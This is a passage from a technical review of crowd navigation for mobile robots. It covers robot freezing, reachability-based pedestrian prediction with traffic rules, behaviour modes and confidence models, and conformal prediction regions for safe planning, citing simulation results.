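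Replanning reduces the conservatism that comes from ignoring later observations. In the earlier calculation, it lets the robot look ahead half a second instead of two, which raises the share of free spots from 0.03 per cent to 32 per cent. It also lets a robot that has stopped move again when a gap opens, so at 0.2 people per square metre the robot could probably advance intermittently.

The robot always has to look ahead for at least the time it needs to stop. If it reacted instantly, the share of spots from which it could drive at 0.3 metres per second would rise from 32 to 50 per cent. At 1 metre per second, the share would rise only from 3 to 6 per cent, because braking takes up most of the stopping time. Density matters more than reaction time. With the original reaction time, the share at 0.3 metres per second falls to about 4 per cent at 0.55 people per square metre and 0.3 per cent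 at 1 person per square metre.

### Steering round places where the robot would freeze

Another option is to avoid getting stuck in the first place. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, developed a method for crowds of up to about 1 person per square metre that doesn't rely on people making way. It works in four steps:

1. The robot uses a depth camera to track the pedestrians in front of it, and picks out those whose movement is bringing them closer.
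2. It predicts where each of them will be a short time later, assuming that they keep walking in the same direction.
3. It draws the smallest convex shape that contains all the predicted positions. This is the potential freezing zone.
4. If its current course leads into the zone, it turns just far enough to avoid it, or passes behind the closest pedestrian if that needs a smaller turn.

In denser crowds, the robot hands control to a learned collision-avoidance policy.

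With Frozone, the robot never froze in the simulations where Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measured freezing. With three earlier methods, it froze every time a pedestrian walked towards it from 3 metres away and stopped in front of it, and in 81 to 100 per cent of trials when the pedestrian started 4 metres away. These tests show that the robot reacts early enough to one person. They involved only one pedestrian, so they don't show whether it can find a way through many.

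In tests with 5 to 15 pedestrians, Frozone got the robot to its goal without a collision in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. It did clearly better than the other methods in a corridor and at a crossing. Among randomly moving people, it only tied with the best of the other methods when there were ten people, and did slightly worse than one of them when there were five. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

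The same idea works at the scale of a building. Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, learn how people typically move through a place such as a museum or a shopping mall. They use these predictions to route a robot through its stops, and update the route as the robot sees new people.

Both methods free up space for the robot by using more realistic predictions, but neither proves that people will behave as predicted. Both also rely on having a less crowded area to send the robot through, and if the only door is in the middle of the crowd, the robot still has to go through the crowd to reach it.

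### What if people do not make way?

If a planner assumes that everyone will yield to whatever path the robot chooses, the robot could hit someone who doesn't. Trautman rejects such a planner as overaggressive and potentially dangerous. His own method makes the weaker assumption that both the robot and the people will adjust, and updates it as the robot observes them. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the evidence gradually outweighs the assumption and the robot goes around them.

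This may be too slow if the person is already close. The method also doesn't guarantee safety, since 19 per cent of runs were unsafe, although it isn't clear how many of those involved people who refused to yield.

In the cafeteria, some people didn't cooperate for reasons the planner could not model. An early version of the robot was too small and thin for diners to notice in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it a human-sized outline, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. One diner noticed the robot turning on the spot, looking for a clear path, and kept stepping in front of it for fun.

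Some recent evidence suggests that robots can navigate moderate crowds even when pedestrians don't cooperate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes simulations with 5, 10 or 15 pedestrians who walk between random goals and never avoid the robot. A robot using a safety filter informed by reachability reached its goal more often than robots using the other methods tested, and its advantage grew with crowd size. Its paths and travel times were similar, so it didn't succeed by taking detours or waiting.

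This is a counterexample to the view that any robot that ignores cooperation must freeze. It is consistent with Trautman's argument, which allows for success below some density. When the filter can't meet its safety condition, it relaxes the condition, so this isn't an example of a worst-case guarantee working in a crowd.

### At what density the trouble starts

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that 0.55 people per square metre is only the density at which robots literally stop, though the cafeteria results are sometimes taken to mean that freezing begins there. They cite a longer 2015 report on the cafeteria work, which found a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. They don't say which measure of performance fell, so the exact factor is hard to interpret, but a robot can clearly become much less useful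 well before it stops.

Problems can appear at even lower average densities. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports simulations of a robot in a factory with up to 50 pedestrians, or about 0.04 per square metre. Above roughly 0.016 people per square metre, the planner could no longer find routes that stayed 1.2 metres away from everyone, so the robot passed closer to people and collisions began. Runs with 50 pedestrians averaged about 2.5 collisions.

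If people were scattered at random at 0.016 per square metre, about 93 per cent of the floor would be more than 1.2 metres from anyone. The robot's difficulties must therefore have come from local clusters or narrow passages. The average density of a whole building is a poor guide to whether a robot can get through a particular aisle, and the factory figure isn't comparable with one from a 20-square-metre cafeteria.

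Studies are also hard to compare because many don't control or report crowd density. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds have this problem, so it's unclear whether a method would still work in a crowd denser than those its developers used.

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that high density isn't necessary for this kind of failure. They simulated one robot and one pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides, with enough room for both to pass at once. They compared three planners:

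- The first predicted the pedestrian's path and then planned around it. It assumed that the pedestrian would walk through the middle of the door, so the robot dodged out of the way unnecessarily.
- The second planned both paths together, but assumed that the pedestrian would be as reluctant to change course at the door as in open space. It expected the pedestrian to slow down and then dash through, and planned a similarly aggressive move for the robot.
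- The third also predicted how each side's willingness to deviate would change near the door. Both passed through together without slowing down or swerving.

This case study by Sun and colleagues was a simulation in which the pedestrian behaved as the third planner predicted. It shows how a robot can misjudge someone's willingness to make room, but not how often this happens with real people.

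## Limiting what pedestrians are assumed to do

One way to give a robot more room to move is to shrink the disturbance bound W to exclude actions that pedestrians almost never take, leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. The safety guarantee then covers only the actions inside the smaller bound. Its value depends on how often pedestrians act outside that bound and how quickly the robot notices when they do.

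### Traffic rules

The Munich method that limits how fast pedestrians are assumed to accelerate has a version for streets, described by Koschi, Pek and colleagues in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. It computes everywhere a person could walk within the method's usual limits on speed and acceleration, then keeps only the places where traffic rules allow the person to be. These are normally the pavements and any crossing where pedestrians have priority.

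People break traffic rules, so the prediction adds more area when a pedestrian breaks one or can no longer keep it:

- If someone is already on a crossing without priority, for example at a red light, the prediction adds all crossings.
- If someone is walking too fast to stop at the kerb, it adds a disc in which they could come to a halt. At 1.4 metres per second, the stopping distance is about 1.6 metres.
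- If someone is already on the roadway, it adds a strip one metre wide along the edge.
- If someone is too far into the road for the disc or the strip to explain, it adds a corridor two metres wide straight across.

The limits on speed and acceleration work differently. If a pedestrian exceeds one, the method raises it to slightly above the measured value.

With this adjustment, a car relying on the predicted set would have recognised half a second late that one recorded pedestrian was crossing. The person had just stepped onto the road at 1.4 metres per second, and the set predicted for the next three seconds did not reach the far side. Half a second later, the person had taken another step, and the new set reached all the way across.

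Koschi and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crossing at 13.8 metres per second as a pedestrian stepped onto it at a red light. Once the pedestrian was on the crossing, the car could avoid a collision only by swerving into the next lane. At 12.5 metres per second, it could still have braked in time.

The sets that Koschi and colleagues computed contained the true positions of all 11 pedestrians recorded from a moving car and all 389 in a recording from Zurich. Liu and colleagues had found slightly lower coverage with the same default limits. Koschi and colleagues probably got higher coverage because they tested only people who were walking.

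Both tests covered only the limits on speed and acceleration. Koschi and colleagues demonstrated the traffic rules on examples and left validating those rules to future work. The guarantee therefore holds if pedestrians stay within the current limits on their movement and obey every rule they haven't yet visibly broken.

These rules help a car much more than a delivery robot that drives on the pavement. The predicted set always includes all the pavement the person could reach on foot, so the rules free no space for the robot there.

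### Behaviour modes from recordings

Where no written rules apply, recordings can show what people usually do. Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, used drone recordings of a large intersection in Tianjin. They cut the trajectories into short pieces and labelled each with a behaviour mode, such as crossing left, crossing illegally or not crossing. To predict where a pedestrian could go, their method works as follows:

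1. It selects the recorded pieces that have the pedestrian's mode, start where the pedestrian might be now, and head within 45 degrees of the same direction.
2. For each time step, it takes the average velocity in those pieces and the largest deviation from it. This gives the range of velocities the pedestrian may choose from.
3. It finds every linear model of motion that fits the selected data, and computes where the pedestrian could get to under any of those models.

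Söderlund and colleagues prove that the result contains the true reachable set if four conditions hold. The robot must have identified the pedestrian's mode correctly, the recordings must be labeled correctly, the recordings must include the most extreme velocities people reach in that mode, and the pedestrian must move according to a linear model with bounded noise.

Using modes made the sets much smaller. For a pedestrian at one corner, the set for nine seconds ahead averaged 652 square metres without modes, 141 for someone crossing to the right and 64 for someone crossing straight ahead. But the sets with modes contained the pedestrian's true position only about 91 per cent of the time at horizons beyond three seconds, compared with about 98 per cent without modes at longer horizons.

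A robot might do worse than 91 per cent. Söderlund and colleagues had not yet built a classifier to predict the mode, and several of their labels depend on where the person goes next, which a robot cannot observe in advance. Even the sets without modes missed about 2 per cent of positions, so the theorem's conditions did not always hold for real pedestrians.

*Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Fragkedaki, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hand-written labels with clusters that a neural network helps to find. The robot matches a pedestrian to the nearest cluster and uses only the recordings in it. On the same intersection data, clusters reduced the average area by 16 per cent, from 309 square metres without modes to 260, while hand labels reduced it by 43 per cent, to 176.

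The sets built from clusters contained the true position more often than those built from hand labels, so part of their extra area improved coverage. The comparison leaves out cases with no matching recordings or too many to process, and a robot would need a fallback for these. A robot could also combine several clusters, which would make its sets larger and safer, but Fragkedaki and colleagues leave open how many it should use.

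### How far to trust a model of someone's goal

Instead of assigning people to modes, a robot can guess where a pedestrian is going and expect them to head there imperfectly. The usual formula is the noisily rational model:

P(u | x) ∝ exp(βQ(x, u))

Here x is the pedestrian's state, and u is now the pedestrian's action, not the robot's. Q(x, u) measures how well the action serves the pedestrian's assumed goal, such as reaching a door. Each action's probability is proportional to the right-hand side. If β is zero, every action is equally likely, and if β is large, the pedestrian almost always takes the best one.

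Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, study robots that treat β as a measure of confidence in the model. Such a robot keeps a belief b over possible values of β and updates it after each observed step by Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) · b_old(β)

If someone keeps taking steps that the presumed goal doesn't explain, low values of β gain weight and the predictions spread out.

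Suppose a pedestrian can step in eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and Q is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the door. The robot considers only β = 0 and β = 3, and starts with a 50 per cent belief in each. With β = 3, a step towards the door has a probability of 0.51 and a step directly away from it 0.0013. With β = 0, both have a probability of 0.125.

After five steps towards the door, the robot's belief in β = 0 is below 0.1 per cent. If the pedestrian then turns back, the belief rises to 8 per cent after one step and 89 per cent after two. But after 20 steps towards the door, it would take seven steps back for β = 0 to become the more likely value. The longer someone behaves as expected, the more slowly the robot detects a change. A simple fix is to mix a little of the original 50–50 belief back in at every step.

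### Keeping only the likely actions

A belief gives probabilities, while a reachable set needs a list of allowed actions. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, convert one into the other with a threshold δ:

U(x, b) = {u : P(u | x, b) ≥ δ}

The predictor drops every action less likely than δ and treats all the others as equally possible. With δ = 0.02 in the example, after the pedestrian takes five steps towards the door, the robot would allow for steps ahead, diagonally ahead and sideways, but not for the three backward directions. After the pedestrian takes two steps back, it would allow for all eight directions.

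The actions that remain depend on the belief, which will change with what the pedestrian does next. Bansal and colleagues therefore add the belief to the state. They use a Hamilton–Jacobi equation to compute which combinations of position and belief are reachable, and then keep only the positions.

If δ is zero, the result is the full forward reachable set. As δ rises, the set shrinks towards the region where an ordinary probabilistic forecast places most of the probability. If δ is too high, the set leaves out places the person may well go.

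The guarantee requires that the pedestrian take only actions with a probability of at least δ given their true goal, and that the robot's belief also assign each of those actions a probability of at least δ. The robot can therefore be wrong about the exact probabilities, as long as it doesn't exclude an action the person is reasonably likely to take.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with the pedestrian's goal as the unknown instead of β. In their simulation, the robot's model assumed that a person was heading for one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. The robot collided with the person when it used an ordinary probabilistic forecast, which gave too little weight to the path straight ahead. The new predictor included that path even at δ = 0.2, and the robot went around the person safely. They repeated the scenario with a small real robot and one person. They reported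 no collision rates, so the experiment shows that the method can fix this particular failure but not how often it would prevent collisions.

A robot that loses confidence also needs time to regain it. In another calculation, the robot initially assigned a 90 per cent probability to a person moving at random, when the person was walking straight. It took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign the same probability to straight walking, depending on how closely the person kept to a straight line. A false alarm could therefore keep the robot overcautious for several seconds.

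A robot also needs time to lose confidence in its model of a pedestrian. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which a robot could become 90 per cent sure that its model of a pedestrian in a bookshop was wrong, if it started at 50 per cent and observed the pedestrian about every 0.45 seconds. The shortest time ranged from 0.9 seconds in the open space near the door to 2.72 seconds in a cramped corner, where every possible step could also have been the start of a detour to the door. A robot that began with more confidence in its model needed longer.

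### Tubes for every level of confidence

The robot needs a new reachable set each time its confidence in its predictions changes, and computing one can take too long. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) compute the sets for all levels of confidence in advance. These sets are forward reachable tubes, which contain every state a person could pass through at any time up to the horizon.

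Nakamura and Bansal's test case is a car driven by a person. A neural network predicts the driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve. The method widens the curve as confidence falls, then keeps only a range around the middle. The limits of this range become extra state variables, which makes the problem 14-dimensional. This is far too large to solve on a grid, so they train a second neural network to approximate the solution. Checking for a collision then takes about 0.004 seconds.

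They tested it on two recorded traffic scenes that the prediction network handled badly. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence adjustment, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped gently. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. The results were the same in the other scene, in which a driver ran a stop sign.

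These tests probably make the method look better than it is, because Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on the same two scenes. The ranges are also surprisingly narrow. At full confidence, a range covers only the middle 7.5 per cent of the bell curve. At the lowest confidence, it still covers only about 41 per cent of the original curve for steering and for acceleration.

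This is less optimistic than it looks, since the tube covers a driver who holds the most extreme value in the range for the full three seconds. But the driver can easily leave that range, and the guarantee holds only if the driver stays within it and the trained network approximates the tube accurately.

### Who leads and who follows

A goal-based model of this kind leaves out how people make room for the robot. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes this reaction when computing the unavoidable set. It models the other person as either a leader, who expects the robot to adjust, or a follower, who adjusts to the robot.

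The robot watches the other driver, updates a joint belief about the driver's role and β, and discards future trajectories that this belief makes very unlikely. The most extreme steering and acceleration in the remaining trajectories become the driver's limits in the game between robot and human. If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the estimate of β falls, almost no trajectory is unlikely enough to discard, and the limits return to the full worst case.

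Tian and colleagues simulated a robot car merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a motorway. A safety filter took over whenever the car reached the edge of the unavoidable set. The table shows how many time steps per run the filter was in control, averaged over 20 runs for each type of driver.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, restricted set | Motorway, full set | Motorway, restricted set |
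|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision. The filter intervened far less often when the driver followed the model, and became nearly fully conservative again when the driver was distracted.

Both parts of the model were necessary. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of roundabout runs. When they kept the estimate but assumed that drivers don't react to the robot, the filter intervened for 24.7 steps even with a cooperative driver, about as often as with the full set. The driver's cooperation didn't fit that assumption, so the robot's confidence in its model fell.

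The guarantee holds as long as the other driver's steering and acceleration stay within the current limits. Real drivers often took more risk than the filter allows. In 200 recorded encounters, some drivers entered states that the restricted set marks as unsafe, though fewer than entered states that the full set marks as unsafe.

All of these tests involved one car and one other driver. A version for pedestrians would need a new model of what people on foot want, and a version for crowds would also have to account for collisions that several people can cause together.

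### A pedestrian who suddenly turns back

Suppose a delivery robot is following a pedestrian, with 2.5 metres between their centres and both moving at 1 metre per second. The pedestrian suddenly turns back, accelerating towards the robot at 2 metres per second squared until they are walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The robot's reaction time, braking rate and contact distance are the same as in the earlier stopping example.

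If the robot decides to stop at the moment the turn begins, it needs a gap of about 1.5 metres to be at rest before contact. If the decision comes D seconds later, it needs about:

1.5 + 2.5D metres

From 2.5 metres, the robot can therefore tolerate a delay of just under 0.4 seconds. If the only limit assumed for the pedestrian had been a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would have kept 3.1 metres away and could have stopped in time.

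| Restriction | Does the set contain the turn? | When does it widen? | Can the robot still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and movement limits | No | Once the robot measures the higher acceleration | Yes, if that takes less than 0.4 seconds |
| Behaviour modes | Only if the selected recordings allow for it | Once the robot selects different recordings | Unknown |
| Confidence in a goal | Not at a typical threshold | After 0.9 to 2.7 seconds at best | No |
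| Leader and follower roles | Probably not | Unknown for a sudden change | Unknown |

The traffic rules don't prevent anyone from walking back the way they came. The acceleration limit excludes the turn, which requires 2 metres per second squared, more than three times the default limit of 0.6. This limit would also let the robot follow much more closely. Ignoring measurement error, it could drive 0.63 metres behind the pedestrian, almost touching them. From there, it could not stop in time however quickly the set widened. Such abrupt turns seem to be rare, judging by the recordings that Liu and colleagues used.

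A reachable set based on behaviour modes is likely to leave out the movement of a pedestrian who turns straight back. Söderlund and colleagues deliberately excluded movements that would take a pedestrian into an area belonging to another mode. They also removed data on people moving slower than 0.5 metres per second, and a pedestrian has to slow below that speed to turn straight back. After the turn, the robot would select different recordings based on the pedestrian's new heading, but neither study of behaviour modes measured how long this switch takes.

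The times for confidence in a goal come from the bookshop calculation. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the robot needs a gap of 3.8 metres. With a gap of only 2.5 metres, it would still be moving at about 0.7 metres per second on contact. Observing the pedestrian more often might shorten the delay, but looking up the new set faster would not, because the robot spends nearly all of the delay waiting for evidence.

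The leader–follower robot bases its estimate of the other person on the last two seconds of movement, so just after the turn most of its data is out of date. The distracted drivers in the simulations ignored the robot from the start, so those results don't show how quickly the set widens when someone changes their behaviour partway through.

If the robot must also be able to stop for a pedestrian who turns back like this, a slow update can cancel the benefit of the smaller set. With a delay of more than about 0.6 seconds, the robot would have to stay further away than the 3.1 metres the plain worst-case rule requires.

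## Statistical regions instead of worst-case sets

Traffic rules, behaviour modes and goal models all require deciding which pedestrian actions to leave out. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does not. It takes any predictor of people's movement and measures how wrong its past predictions were. It then draws a region around each new prediction, large enough to contain the person with a chosen probability, and the robot stays out of that region. This gives up the worst-case guarantee, since at 95 per cent coverage a pedestrian may do anything in the remaining 5 per cent of cases.

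### From past errors to a radius

Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 pedestrians in the delivery robot's corridor. The predictor guesses where each person will be one second later, and its error is the distance from the guess to the true position. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, works as follows:

1. Collect n errors from recordings that the predictor did not learn from.
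2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a failure probability δ and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest error as the radius. The brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, the radius is the 95th smallest error, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. A new error has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling within the radius if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent recordings of the same kind of situation meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it lies within the radius if its rank is 95 or lower.

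The argument works for any predictor and any distribution of errors. A poor predictor gets a larger radius. But successive errors in one recording are usually not exchangeable, because if one prediction of a person's position is far off, the next is likely to be far off too. The engineer therefore takes only one error per recording for each prediction time.

The 95 per cent is also an average, both over the sets of people the engineer might have recorded and over pedestrians. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a particular radius typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points, depending on which people the engineer recorded. If one person in 20 is a running child, the region could miss every running child and still cover 95 per cent of pedestrians.

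### Why 20 steps need 399 recordings

A robot that plans 20 steps ahead needs all 20 regions to hold. The usual tool is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one region fails to the sum of their individual failure probabilities, however the failures are related. To keep the overall probability of failure at or below 5 per cent, the engineer can allow each step a 0.25 per cent chance of failure.

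The rank ⌈(n+1) × 0.9975⌉ must not exceed n, because there are only n errors to rank. This requires (n+1) × 0.0025 to be at least 1, so n must be at least 399, whereas a single step at 95 per cent needs only 19 recordings. With fewer than 399 recordings, the method gives an infinite radius. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error in the collection, so one unusual recording can determine it.

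### Planning around the regions

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) builds these regions into a planner. At each step, a neural network predicts where the pedestrians will be, and the planner looks for a new path that stays at least the usual safety distance plus the region's radius away from every predicted position.

Their theorem guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that the robot keeps its safety distance throughout a run of T steps. It has two demanding conditions. The robot must not change how people move, and the planner must find a permitted path at every step. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that freezes because its planner finds no path.

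In a simulation with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration recordings and 20 steps, the regions contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test cases. That is well above the required 95 per cent, probably because the union bound is conservative. In a second test, a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians came too close to them in one of 100 runs. A planner that fixed its whole path at the start found no solution there, because the regions for times far ahead were too large.

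The intersection test did not follow the theorem exactly. Lindemann and colleagues had only 1,500 recordings, so they split the 5 per cent failure probability over 30 steps, although each run had 60. The union bound therefore guarantees only 90 per cent for a whole run. They also let the planner enter the regions, with a penalty, when it had no other option. Both tests used pedestrian trajectories collected beforehand, so the results don't show what happens when people react to the robot.

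### The robot changes the people it has to predict

The main objection to the method is that the robot's presence can change how pedestrians move. If the engineer recorded the 99 pedestrians in a corridor without a robot, they mostly walked straight through. Once a robot drives towards them, some step aside and others stop to look. The new errors come from a different distribution, so they are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

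Recording people with the robot present doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new recordings give a new radius, which changes the robot's path, and people then react to the new path. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They argue that their assumption roughly holds for a car that drives cautiously, and suggest enlarging the regions to allow for limited changes in behaviour.

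The shift's effect on coverage depends on how strongly people react. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and used a predictor that ignored this reaction. When they also calibrated the radius without the reaction, coverage fell from the intended 90 per cent to almost zero.

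The loss was much smaller in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a robot crossing a crowd of ten people who avoided it and each other. Regions calibrated without the robot still contained a person's next five positions 85 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for regions that allowed for the robot. The union bound required only 75 per cent.

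### Adjusting the radius during the run

One reply is to drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the radius as errors come in. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, replace the fixed failure probability δ with a value δₜ that changes after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last region missed the person and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. With δ = 0.05, a miss lowers δₜ 19 times as much as a hit raises it. A lower δₜ gives a larger radius.

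The guarantee needs no assumption about how people behave, but it applies only to the average coverage of one-step-ahead predictions over time. If δₜ starts at 0.05 and γ is also 0.05, it guarantees average coverage of at least 85 per cent after 20 steps and 94.8 per cent after 1,000. The predicted regions could meet this guarantee by reliably containing people who are far from the robot, yet miss them during its few close encounters.

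The rule can also overcorrect. With the same settings, two misses in a row push δₜ below zero, which makes the radius infinite and leaves the planner without a permitted path.

Dixit and colleagues tested their method on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee, so the evidence on crowds comes from later comparisons. In Huang and colleagues' ten-person simulation, the more cautious of two adaptive versions reached 96 per cent coverage when the robot replanned at every step. But the robot took 13 seconds per trip on average and succeeded in 96 of 100 runs, whereas with fixed regions calibrated without the robot, it took 11.3 seconds and succeeded in all 100.

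### Simulating how people will react

Huang and colleagues instead calibrate the regions for the path the robot is about to take:

1. The robot plans a path as if its predictions were exact.
2. A simulator runs the crowd several times, with people reacting to a robot on that path.
3. The errors in these runs give new radii.
4. The robot replans with the new radii and returns to the second step, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

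The guarantee holds if the planner finds a permitted path, simulated people react as real people do, and the loop settles, so that the last path produces the same human behaviour as the one before. For N people over T steps, with a failure probability α for each region, the probability of no collision is then at least 1 − αNT.

In the ten-person test, α was 0.05 and the robot predicted five steps ahead, so the bound is 1 − (10 × 5 × 0.05) = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A guarantee of 95 per cent would need an α of 0.001 and at least 999 calibration errors for each step.

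The higher coverage also didn't lead to more successful trips. When the robot carried out five steps before replanning, it reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs with simulated reactions and in 99 with the fixed regions. These results give no sign of a safety benefit, though the difference is too small to mean much.

The test probably favoured the method, because the people in it followed the same avoidance rules as the people in the robot's simulator. Huang and colleagues think this similarity is also why one round of simulation was enough, and they expect to need more rounds for real crowds.

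### Correcting for each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, whose work appeared at the control conference L4DC in June 2026, avoid needing an accurate simulator by limiting how much each new plan can change people's behaviour. In each episode, their robot carries out one plan many times, calculates a radius q from people's actual movements, and then updates the plan.

The method assumes that if no command in the plan changes by more than some amount, nobody's path shifts by more than β times that amount. The next radius is therefore q plus β times the change in the plan. This is circular, because the planner needs the radius before it can make the new plan. To get round this, the method also assumes a limit on how much the plan changes when the radius does. Multiplying the two limits gives a number κ. If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than the current radius r, a safe next radius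 is:

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a test with six simulated quadrotors, the robot started with a radius of 8 metres and κ was 0.6. The first measured q was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

The guarantee applies to each episode, which is stronger than a guarantee about the long-run average. With 95 per cent confidence over the collected data, each episode under the new plan is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The confidence requirement protects against unlucky calibration data but makes the radius larger. With 1,000 episodes, the method takes the 939th smallest error, whereas without this requirement it would take the 901st. It scores each episode by its largest error at any step, so it doesn't need to split the failure probability across steps.

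In the test with a car and a pedestrian, the corrected radius settled at about 0.78 and kept coverage at or above the 90 per cent target. A version that recalibrated after each episode without the correction had almost no coverage in the early episodes, which is good evidence that recalibration alone can fail. The quadrotor test is less informative about safety, because none of the methods had a collision and the other aircraft had also learned to avoid collisions.

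The limit β is the weakest part of the argument. A pedestrian deciding at a doorway whether to wait or step out in front of the robot may step out if the robot is slightly slower, which changes their position by metres. A β large enough to allow for this would probably push κ above 1, and the formula would no longer apply. The method also needs an initial radius known to be safe and hundreds of runs of the same situation under the same plan, which a factory route might offer but a busy street would not.

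### Planning first and checking afterwards

*CoCoNav*, published in August 2026, mainly addresses the problem of planners finding no permitted path. Guo and colleagues adjust the radii during the run, based on both the latest miss and the accumulated total. Their planner penalizes paths that cross the regions but doesn't forbid them, so it always produces a path. A separate check then tests whether that path stays outside the regions. If it doesn't, the robot checks a list of alternatives, such as slowing, turning or holding still, and brakes if none passes.

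The guarantee is again a long-run average. The share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most the sum of δ, the share on which it failed to detect someone, the share on which it found no action that passed the check, and a term that shrinks with time. This last term shrinks so slowly that going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. In a dense crowd, the share of steps with no action that passes the check could also become large, and the results don't include how often this happened.

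Guo and colleagues simulated 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians in a 10-by-10-metre area, with ten trials per setting. Their robot reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of trials in every setting, with collisions in at most 10 per cent. The adaptive method of Dixit and colleagues kept collisions rare but became far too cautious. With eight people walking towards it, a robot using that method averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached its goal within the time limit.

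With only ten trials, chance can change the collision rate a lot. For eight people moving in mixed directions, CoCoNav has a collision rate of 10 per cent in the main comparison and 20 per cent in a later test of its components, in what appears to be the same setting, a difference of one trial.

In the component test, trips took 47 seconds on average when the planner treated the regions as nearly strict limits, 27 when it could cross them freely, and 29 when it could cross them freely but the robot checked the path afterwards. The robot's average closest distance to a pedestrian was 0.65 metres with the near-strict limits, 0.52 with free crossing alone, and 0.56 with the added check. The check may have increased the distance slightly, but the difference is smaller than the variation between trials.

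### Giving the regions to a learned policy

A robot can also learn how to use the regions. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for good outcomes. The policy receives each predicted position and the current radius of the region around it, and training limits how far the robot enters the regions over a whole run. There is no formal guarantee that the finished policy avoids collisions.

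In crowds like those it had trained on, the robot collided in 2.9 per cent of runs, compared with 7.3 per cent for a similar policy without the regions. But its paths were 25 per cent longer, averaging 24.3 metres instead of 19.4, and its trips took 36 per cent more time. Supplying the radii without the training limit reduced collisions only to 5.9 per cent and hardly lengthened the paths. Most of the drop in collisions and nearly all of the extra path length therefore came from training the robot to stay out of the regions.

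In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (October 2026), Li, Guo and Li try to recover some of that room by changing the shape of the regions. If a predictor mostly misjudges how fast people walk, its errors lie along their direction of travel. A circle large enough to contain these errors also blocks space to either side. Li and colleagues use past errors to stretch each region in the direction where the predictor errs most, and adjust its size during the run.

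They also cap the size so that a run of misses cannot make a region huge, but with the cap, the usual long-run guarantee no longer holds. The target coverage was 90 per cent, but in crowds that moved differently from the training crowds, the ellipses achieved 79 to 88 per cent. Circles achieved 73 to 85 per cent and took up two and a half times as much area.

Li and colleagues tested their own policy and Yao and colleagues' policy with 20 simulated people in a 12-by-12-metre area. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The middle column shows results for the new training method, which penalises the worst 5 per cent of runs, with the circular regions kept.

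| Change in the crowd | Yao and colleagues | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cross the robot's route | 26.8 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| People merge into its route | 19.9 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| People speed up partway through | 30.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

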